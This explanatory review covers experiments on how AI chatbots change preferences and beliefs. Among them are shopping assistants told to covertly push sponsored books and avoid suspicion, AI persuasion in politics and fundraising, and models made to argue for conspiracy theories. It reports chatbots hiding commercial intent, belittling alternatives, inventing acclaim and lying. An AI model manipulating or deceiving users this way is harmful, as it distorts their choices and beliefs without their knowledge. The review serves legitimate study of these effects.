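# How conversations with AI change what people want and believe, and whether knowing about the persuasion protects them

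## What does it mean for a conversation to change a preference?

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and can hold long conversations. People ask them for facts and, increasingly, for advice on what to buy and what to think about public issues. Research on AI persuasion measures how much these conversations change people's opinions and choices, and whether people resist the influence once they know about it.

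A reader who wants a new novel tells a chatbot what she usually enjoys. The chatbot suggests five books and describes one of them especially warmly, and she takes that one. The shop that runs the chatbot had told it to promote that book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) put e-book readers in much this position in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The reader in the example may have picked up a new belief about the book, perhaps that critics loved it. She may now like it better than the other four. Or she may simply have taken the book in front of her.

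### Preferences, beliefs, attitudes and choices

A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, so having one means liking one novel better than another, rather than just liking a novel. A belief is about what is true, and a choice is an action. An attitude is how far a person supports or opposes something, such as a tax or a political party, and researchers usually ask people to rate it from 0 to 100.

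People choose for many reasons, so their choices don't always show what they like. A polite dinner guest might leave the last apple in the bowl even though she would like it, but take it if there were also an orange. This is a problem for economists who have wanted to define preferences by choices alone, as Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Researchers therefore look at both what people say they like and what they choose.

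Preferences depend partly on beliefs. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may drop the preference if a chatbot convinces her that it doesn't, even though she still wants healthy teeth. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information could explain most apparent changes in taste, including the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably doesn't cover every case, since people also seem to change what they value.

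A conversation's effect on attitudes can also differ from its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to talk UK adults into signing real petitions, in conversations of about seven minutes. The conversations raised both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but the versions of the chatbot that moved attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight in the second it was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, a moderate relation could have gone undetected. However, an exploratory analysis also found a difference between the two effects. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition,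 while signing rose mainly among people who already had, which suggests that a conversation can get supporters to act without changing their minds.

The reverse also happens. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two invented food supplements. A model instructed to use manipulative tactics made more people switch which supplement they preferred, as measured on a rating scale, than a set of printed arguments did. The researchers found no corresponding difference in how many people would give up bonus money for a trial of the product.

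### Preferences that people build while choosing

Decision research since the late 1960s makes it doubtful that the reader arrived with a ranking of novels in her head, which the chatbot then respected or overrode. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed the evidence that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it. He borrowed a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thought the evidence on preferences best fit the third umpire's view.

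The best-known demonstration took place in a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten in 12 of losing 5. Each bet wins 9 chips on average, and players picked the two about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had picked the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

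The same people gave opposite rankings when asked in two different ways. Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amount of money on offer, so people start from the 79 chips and don't adjust downwards far enough, while a plain choice draws attention to the odds. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to match to a price, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

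An experimenter can repeatedly take money from someone who holds both rankings by selling her the riskier bet at her own high price, letting her swap it for the safer bet she prefers, and buying that back at her own lower price. Economists were reluctant to believe that people reversed their preferences this way. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People get very little of that practice, feedback or penalty when they buy a novel or form a view on pension policy.

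More ordinary preferences seem steadier than those Slovic had in mind, which involve important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were accompanied by large shifts in several related preferences, though the threshold was strict, requiring at least two of six ratings to move by three or more points on a seven-point scale.

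An adviser can help shape a person's preference when the person has no settled ranking of the options. Discussing an example raised by the philosopher MacLean, Slovic argued that a doctor who lays out a patient's options is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating. A chatbot that asks whether a reader wants a gripping book or a beautifully written one is in a similar position, because the question makes one quality count for more. This can help the reader, but there may be no earlier ranking against which to check the final choice, and an adviser who favours one option can shape the ranking to suit it.

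### Informing, persuading, steering and manipulating

Informing someone means giving her facts and letting her draw the conclusion. Persuasion is broader, and Akbulut and colleagues count any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. They call it rational persuasion when the persuader is open about the goal and offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. The novel case is an example of steering, which means guiding a user towards an option that someone else has chosen.

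Whether a chatbot is steering someone depends on whose goal the conversation serves, and it can steer using only true statements. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts a person to stand up. The agent may do this because vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour, and the wording could be identical in both cases.

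Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers still disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The reader knows that the chatbot recommended a book, but not that the shop instructed it to, and nothing in the chat would lead her to find out. The account explains rather well why manipulation seems to threaten a person's autonomy, since people cannot examine an influence they are unaware of.

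The view that manipulation must be hidden has trouble explaining why people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, since these are hard to miss. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposes instead that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a lapse of will. The dispute affects whether a warning can end manipulation. If manipulation must be hidden, a full disclosure that people understand ends it by definition, however many of them still buy the promoted book. On Noggle's account, a clearly labeled sales pitch can still manipulate people by exaggerating.

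A chatbot can steer people's opinions without relying on crude tactics. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Both versions shifted opinions more than printed arguments did, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two versions' effects.

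### What a chatbot can do that an advertisement cannot

An ordinary online advertisement is separate from the material around it, so people can scroll past it, block it or learn to recognise it, although Salvi and colleagues point out that many still struggle to tell which search results are advertisements. A ranked list influences people through the order of its items. A shopper can't say "that looks too long for me" to an advertisement or a ranked list and get a reply.

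A chatbot promoting a book can ask a reader what she last enjoyed and describe the book in those terms. If she objects to the length, it can answer that the chapters are short. If she mentions a rival title, it can find a drawback. Each reply depends on what she has just said, so the case for the book fits her more closely as the conversation goes on. The chatbot makes this case in the same voice it used a moment earlier to tell her when the author was born. Nothing separates the promotion from the rest of the conversation, and an outsider who cannot see the system's instructions and logs will have difficulty telling them apart.

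The same abilities are useful to a shopper when nobody is steering her. She may have only a vague idea of what she wants from a catalogue of thousands of books, and a conversation can help her put it into words and think through the trade-offs.

### How researchers measure a shift

Researchers usually measure a change in opinion by comparing people's ratings on the 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation. For purchases, they usually measure the share of people who choose a sponsored product, meaning one that someone has paid or told the system to promote. That share has to be compared with a baseline, because if one product in five is sponsored, people choosing at random will pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

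A further measure is how much people want what they chose. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or give it up for $1. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when offered $2, but about 35% kept the book when offered $1, so the researchers used $1 to leave room for that share to rise or fall.

People's ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to any chatbot, so before-and-after change is not enough to measure persuasion. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to the persuasive system or a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, and the difference between them afterwards is the persuasion effect. If support rises by 9 points after a persuasive chat and by 2 points in the comparison group, the effect is 7 points. Its size depends on what the comparison group did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their comparison group a chat on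 a neutral topic, so their effects include everything the persuasive chat supplied. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group one-sided arguments on cards, which is a harder test because the cards persuade too.

A few statistical terms recur in this research:

- A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. If the share buying a product goes from 20% to 30%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, although it has also grown by half.
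- A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. If half of a group answers 40 and half answers 60, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A conversation that raises the average by 2 points then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, AI beat professional fundraisers at changing attitudes by 5.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.5.

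When an interval includes zero, the study hasn't shown an effect, but it hasn't ruled one out. For example, if a warning seems to lower sales of a sponsored product by 6 points, with an interval from a 14-point fall to a 2-point rise, the warning may be useless or it may work very well.

To compare warnings across experiments, it helps to calculate the share removed, which is the part of a persuasion effect that disappears when people are warned. Suppose 20% of shoppers choose a product without any persuasion and 32% choose it after talking to a persuasive chatbot, an effect of 12 points. If 26% choose it when they are warned before the chat, the effect is 6 points, and the warning has removed (12 − 6) ÷ 12, or 50%. The warning would seem less effective if we compared only the 32% and 26% who chose the product. The share removed should be reported with the original effect, because a drop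 from 2 points to 1 is also 50%, and in most studies a change that small would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

### Ways of being aware

"Knowing about the persuasion" can mean at least six things.

- An identity label is a notice that the user is talking to an AI or reading text that an AI wrote.
- A general warning is a notice that companies and others can instruct AI systems to persuade, without saying what this system is after.
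- A sponsorship label marks a given product as one that somebody is paying to promote.
- An intent disclosure states what this particular system is trying to make the user think or do.
- Detection is the user's own recognition, during or after the conversation, that the system was steering.
- Being told afterwards, which researchers call debriefing, means learning about the steering once the conversation is over and the choice made.

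A user can have one kind of awareness without the others. Our reader knew that she was talking to an AI, but she could not have learned about the shop's instruction from that. A notice also doesn't guarantee what psychologists call persuasion knowledge, an understanding of persuaders' motives and tactics that a person can use to cope with them. Experiments sometimes combine several notices. Salvi and colleagues paired their sponsorship label with an opening statement that the chatbot would promote some products, so we cannot separate the effects of the two in their experiment.

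## How far can a shopping chatbot change what people choose?

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The titles came from Goodreads lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and their Kindle prices averaged $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid them the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this would happen until all the data had been collected.

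The shopping software randomly marked one in five of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. If sponsorship had no effect on what people chose, they would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, which is the baseline.

Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- In the search condition, they typed queries into an ordinary search page. It listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top.
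- In the chat placement condition, they asked a chatbot, which showed five books at a time in a row they could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but every book kept its ordinary catalogue description.
- In the chat persuasion condition, the display was the same, but the chatbot wrote its own descriptions. The researchers had instructed it to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and not to admit it.
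- In the labelled persuasion condition, the chatbot also pushed. This time the researchers warned participants beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted book.
- In the concealed persuasion condition, the researchers told the chatbot both to push the sponsored book and to avoid arousing suspicion.

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2. About 400 people took part in each condition.

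| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
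| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between search and chat placement could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement, with a 95% interval from 25.4 to 43.3. Salvi and colleagues also report that the rate was nearly triple that under search placement, where it was 22.4%, not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. The comparison with chat placement is more useful because both groups used the same interface and saw the sponsored book in the same position.

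The persuasion worked with all five models. The share of sponsored choices ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each condition had only about 80 people per model, and the differences between models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These figures show what a chatbot can do when it is told to be forceful, and a commercial assistant might get gentler instructions. In the unlabelled persuasion conditions, the instructions also said that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more willing to go along. The sponsored book was always one of the five closest matches to the person's request, so it usually fitted what they wanted, although the catalogue was limited and some unusual requests produced only poor matches. A shop would presumably find it harder to promote a book that fitted badly. But Salvi and colleagues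 point out that real advertisers could match their promotions to each customer's tastes, and might do better than a random draw.

### How the chatbots promoted a book

To find out what the chatbots were doing, the researchers listed 11 tactics, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three AI models read every book description in the 1,207 persuasion conversations, and the researchers counted a tactic as present only if all three models found it. On a test sample of 75 descriptions, the models' labels closely matched those of two human researchers.

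In the chat persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and hardly any of the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often than other books. They also made plausible claims about a book's acclaim that had no basis in the catalogue, and did so 43 points more often for sponsored books. Provably false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

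The chatbots also made the unsponsored books sound less appealing. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more often gave them a flat description that offered no reason to be interested. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. Their language about sponsored books was also more confident and less analytical, whereas earlier work had found that AI persuaded people mainly through evidence and analysis.

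Salvi and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with success. They compared conversations by how unequally the chatbot had applied each tactic to sponsored and unsponsored books, holding the condition and the model constant. A conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every unsponsored book and never about a sponsored one was 20.9 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it hedged about both equally. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Praise had no significant association with success.

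The researchers conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book. This may be right, but the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without praise to compare. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 10.9 to 31.0 points for hedging and from 3.8 to 19.8 for personal tailoring, so tailoring could have the larger effect.

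The figures also don't establish that hedging caused anyone to choose a sponsored book. Suppose a reader asks for something short and funny, and the sponsored book fits but the other four are long and grim. Even an honest assistant would attach caveats to those four, and the reader would probably have chosen the funny one without them. Hedging and sponsored choices would then occur together because both depend on how well the books fit the request. The sponsored book was picked at random, but the chatbot chose its tactics in response to the conversation. To isolate the effect of hedging, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by forbidding it in half of the conversations.

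The concealed condition gives some further evidence, because the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions and the tactics changed as a result. When told to avoid suspicion, the chatbots treated the books more equally, and sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. The persuasion effect over chat placement shrank by about 60%, from 34.4 points to 13.8. The researchers attribute 57% of the fall to the milder tactics, but their calculation uses the same associations, so it has the same weakness.

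### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

In the chat persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. People who became suspicious could usually tell which book the chatbot was promoting, so the overall score of 17.9% is low almost entirely because the others noticed nothing.

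Some people reported bias even when nobody was trying to persuade them. In the search condition, 11.7% did so, and their guesses about which books the page favoured were right 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, only 14.6% of people reported bias, not significantly more than in the search or chat placement conditions, although the chatbot had changed many of their choices.

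The labelled condition is harder to interpret. The researchers had warned these participants and labelled the sponsored products, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice, so the labels identified sponsored products but did not help people recognise the sales pitch. The wording of the question may also have contributed. A shopper could see a "Sponsored" label, understand it and still think the recommendations were fair, so she would report no bias. The researchers did not ask people whether they had seen the labels, so we can't tell how many overlooked them.

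### What the label did to choices

The researchers had predicted that the label and warning would reduce sponsored choices. The share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the 5.7-point difference was not significant. This does not show that labels don't work, and we can calculate what range of effects the result leaves open.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the same study. It was 2.4 points for the unlabelled condition and 2.5 for the labelled one. To get the standard error of the difference, we square the two figures, add them and take the square root:

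√(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or 6.8 points here. The label's effect could therefore lie anywhere between a fall of about 12.5 points and a rise of about 1 point. Set against the original persuasion effect of 34.4 points, the share removed is 17%, but the data are compatible with anything from 36% to slightly below zero, which would mean that the label helped the chatbot. (This treats the 34.4 points as exact, and allowing for its own uncertainty would widen the range a little.)

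Salvi and colleagues' main analysis gives a wider interval, from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. They made ten comparisons, one for each pair of conditions, and corrected for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck. The correction is reasonable, but it makes a modest effect harder to detect. On the wider interval, the label could have removed as much as 44% of the effect.

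The experiment was too small to settle whether the label has an effect. The researchers chose groups of 400 to detect differences of about 10 points. If the label's true effect were 5.7 points, a study this size would find a significant difference only a little more than a third of the time, even without the correction.

The label's effect also varied by model. With four of the five, fewer people chose sponsored books when there was a label. The fall was 13.8 points with Gemini 3 Pro, 12.3 with Claude Opus 4.5, 11.6 with DeepSeek v3.2 and 3.2 with Qwen3. With GPT-5.2, sponsored choices rose from 47.6% to 60.0%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 promoted the books less strongly when it had to do so secretly, or perhaps the rise is chance, since each of these figures comes from about 80 people. Without GPT-5.2, the average fall would be about 10 points. Dropping a model after seeing the results would be wrong,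 but the pattern is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

The two groups also took part at different times, the unlabelled group between 19 and 26 January and the labelled group between 9 and 11 February, so random assignment can't ensure that they were alike. Salvi and colleagues recruited and screened both groups in the same way, so the groups were probably similar, but the label's apparent effect is only a few points, and a difference that small could have arisen between the two dates. The labelled and concealed conditions ran together in February, so this problem doesn't affect the 14.8-point difference between them.

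The evidence is much clearer that most of the persuasive effect remained despite the label. Sponsored choices in the labelled condition were still 28.6 points higher than under chat placement, and even the corrected interval, from 19.5 to 37.8, is far from zero. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without the label, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Whether people wanted the books they chose

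Before debriefing, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, and no difference between conditions was significant after correction. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily given up the book for cash.

Another explanation is that most people didn't care much which book they got. More than 60% in every condition took a dollar over a book of their own choosing, from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Someone who likes five books about equally is easy to steer, and is about as likely to keep one as another. The figures also cover everyone in a condition, including the 39% of the persuasion group who chose an unsponsored book, so they don't measure precisely how much people valued the sponsored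 ones. Still, the chatbots probably didn't leave many people with books they disliked. If they had, we would expect the persuasion groups to have kept fewer books than the others, but they kept slightly more.

People who used a chatbot also rated the overall experience higher than people who used the search page. On a five-point scale, the chat persuasion group rated it 4.2, compared with 3.8 for the search page group. Chatbot users were no more confident that the book suited them.

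The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. They had expected no change, but the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. In the chat persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, or about one in six, switched to the cash, and five people switched the other way.

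The fall was almost as large, at 5.0 points, among people who had seen the labels. If they had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, the debriefing should have affected them less. Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels. The debriefing described the study as one of AI manipulation.

In the search condition, the fall was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest from this that trust built in conversation may be especially fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. The fall under chat persuasion was about 4 points larger than under search, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference is probably real. But the fall under chat placement was 3.2 points, which is too close to the search result to show that conversation alone makes trust more fragile.

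All of these results come from single sessions, with a median length of about 11 minutes, involving a cheap product. People may be harder to persuade when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a pension. They might also trust a chatbot more, or be more suspicious of it, after using it for a year. Salvi and colleagues list these as open questions.

### Experiments with other products

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a simpler choice. Participants learned about two products by talking to a shopping assistant, then said which one they would buy in a hypothetical purchase. The researchers told the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, to ask about the person's preferences and subtly favour one product without lying. They varied which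 product it favoured.

Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of people would have changed their choice if the assistant had favoured the other product. They compared people pushed towards one product with people pushed towards the other, whereas the 34.4-point effect in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment came from comparing people whom a chatbot pushed towards a book with people whom nobody pushed. If both pushes in Werner and colleagues' experiment were equally strong, each moved only about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen without one. Participants also rated the favoured product as 19% more attractive, so the assistant seems to have changed how much they liked the products as well as which one they picked.

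Despite the paper's title, 61% of the participants noticed the steering, far more than in the unlabelled e-book conditions. Steering is probably easier to notice when a chatbot keeps returning to one of two products than when it recommends one novel out of thousands, and GPT-4 was an older model with simple instructions. The steering had a smaller but still significant effect on people who noticed it. Awareness may have partly protected them, but people were not assigned to notice at random. A shopper who already preferred the other product would be more likely both to notice the assistant pushing against her preference and to stick with her choice, which could produce the same result even if noticing gave her no protection.

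A shop may also want customers to spend more, whichever product they choose. Werner and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation in which a shopper asks for a leather bag. The assistant suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one, learns that she carries a laptop, and sells her the fabric bag with a matching laptop sleeve. Zac and Gal tested whether chatbots raise spending by giving 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used standard online search, and two others had help from ChatGPT or Gemini. The fourth group used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

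People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who searched. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The Amazon user ratings of the products they chose did not differ meaningfully between the groups. But ratings are a rough guide to quality. The customised chatbot urged one participant to "invest just a bit more" in a black T-shirt because it would last longer, and average ratings may not reveal whether it did. The groups were also small, at around 66 people each if the researchers divided participants equally.

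Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also increased spending, although nobody had told them to promote anything. Zac and Gal attribute this largely to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often charge more for their name. A chatbot can therefore change what people buy without anyone instructing it to. Labelling sponsorship or disclosing intent would not apply in that case, because there is no sponsor or hidden aim to disclose. The customised version added slightly warmer and more emotional language.

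Participants who used the chatbots also reported lower trust and found the task harder than those who searched, but they spent more. Low trust in AI in general evidently didn't stop people from following its suggestions, at least when the price difference was about a euro.

In the food-supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, ratings shifted with no detectable change in spending, which suggests a limit on these effects. In the e-book experiment, participants were getting one book anyway, so choosing the sponsored one cost them nothing. Following the chatbot did cost Zac and Gal's participants something, but only a modest amount. We can't tell from these experiments whether a chatbot can get people to spend a large sum on something they would not otherwise have bought.

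### Shoppers who turn suggestions down

People may be choosier in everyday shopping than the experiments imply. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026), a Scripps News story, reports that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest. The story's summary credits this to "new research" but doesn't name a company or university, give the number of shoppers or define a rejection, so the figure is weak evidence against a randomised experiment.

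Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't conflict with the experiments. Everyone in the e-book study's chat conditions saw at least five books and took one, so they all rejected at least 80% of the chatbot's suggestions. Most people in the persuasion condition still took a sponsored book. We would expect a high rejection rate whenever an assistant offers several options. To find out whether shoppers resist steering, we would need to know whether they reject promoted products as often as the others.

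Surveys on trust are more relevant, although most come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In a survey of 322 US consumers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 31% would let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies, and 28% their choices of personal electronics. In an Envision Horizons survey reported in EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*, 36.7% of people were comfortable buying everyday household items mainly on an AI's recommendation, but only 5.8% were comfortable buying baby products that way. People seem to be more careful when a mistake would matter more.

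Many shoppers also say they check what the AI tells them. WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags* reports the company Product.ai's finding that 43% of online shoppers use AI to help them shop and 86% verify its recommendations elsewhere before buying. *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025), a study by the advertising trade body IAB, had 150 American AI users record themselves during more than 450 shopping sessions, so its evidence doesn't rest only on what they remembered. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Shopping Is Limited As Shoppers Verify On Websites* reports that shoppers in this research went on to retailers' sites, reviews and forums to confirm details. Broken links and wrong prices or specifications had given them reason to be wary.

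Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed a check that most shoppers say they make. A persuasive chatbot could well have a smaller effect in ordinary use, particularly for expensive products. Every book in the experiment cost $10 or less, and in Product.ai's survey, 42% of online shoppers said they would not trust an AI's recommendation for a purchase over $25 without consulting another source.

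Checking helps less when shoppers look up only the recommended book. They can discover that the chatbot invented an award, but if the book is decent, as most in the catalogue were, the reviews will confirm that it is good and they will buy it. They would have to look up the other four books too to learn that the chatbot had undersold them.

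## How far do conversations move beliefs, and what in them does the work?

Researchers have run much larger experiments on political persuasion than on shopping, which lets them separate several reasons why a conversation might change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the largest in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about politics, covering 707 issues in total. The researchers told the model to argue for a position, which the participant rated before and after the conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

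### How far opinions moved

Across the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who started out opposed, the shift was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal information would move opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 among opponents. They picked the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, so that a lucky result would not inflate the estimate.

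Shifts were smaller for presidential candidates, about whom people hold firmer views than about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. In the main US result, as reported by Bailey and Torres in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (2025), likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a pro-Harris model. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

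Some people changed how they said they would vote. In the US, the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one, and the gap for Trump was 2.2 points in the other direction. The gaps were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two Canadian candidates, and 9.5 and 6.3 for the two Polish ones. As in the two-product shopping experiment, these figures compare people pushed in opposite directions, so each push accounts for only part of the gap. The US gaps may be smaller because Americans already knew a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

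The people in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this didn't prevent the effect, but the experiments had no comparison group of voters who didn't know, so we can't tell whether knowing made the effect smaller.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. The others came from three skilled groups: the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions for the experiment and did about eight hours of paid research. The top-ranked persuader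 in each skilled group won £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 points |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement could have been due to chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. However, having to type may have put the experts at a disadvantage, since canvassers and debaters usually speak.

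The AI also raised more money than the canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

### Arguing people into false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades people mainly when it has the better case. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the US government staged the 9/11 attacks. The researchers then randomly instructed a model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

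The researchers began with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, moved belief by 16 to 25 points, depending on the model and direction.

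The truth did have some advantages. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also more cautious in public than in private. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it on social media fell by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was significant.

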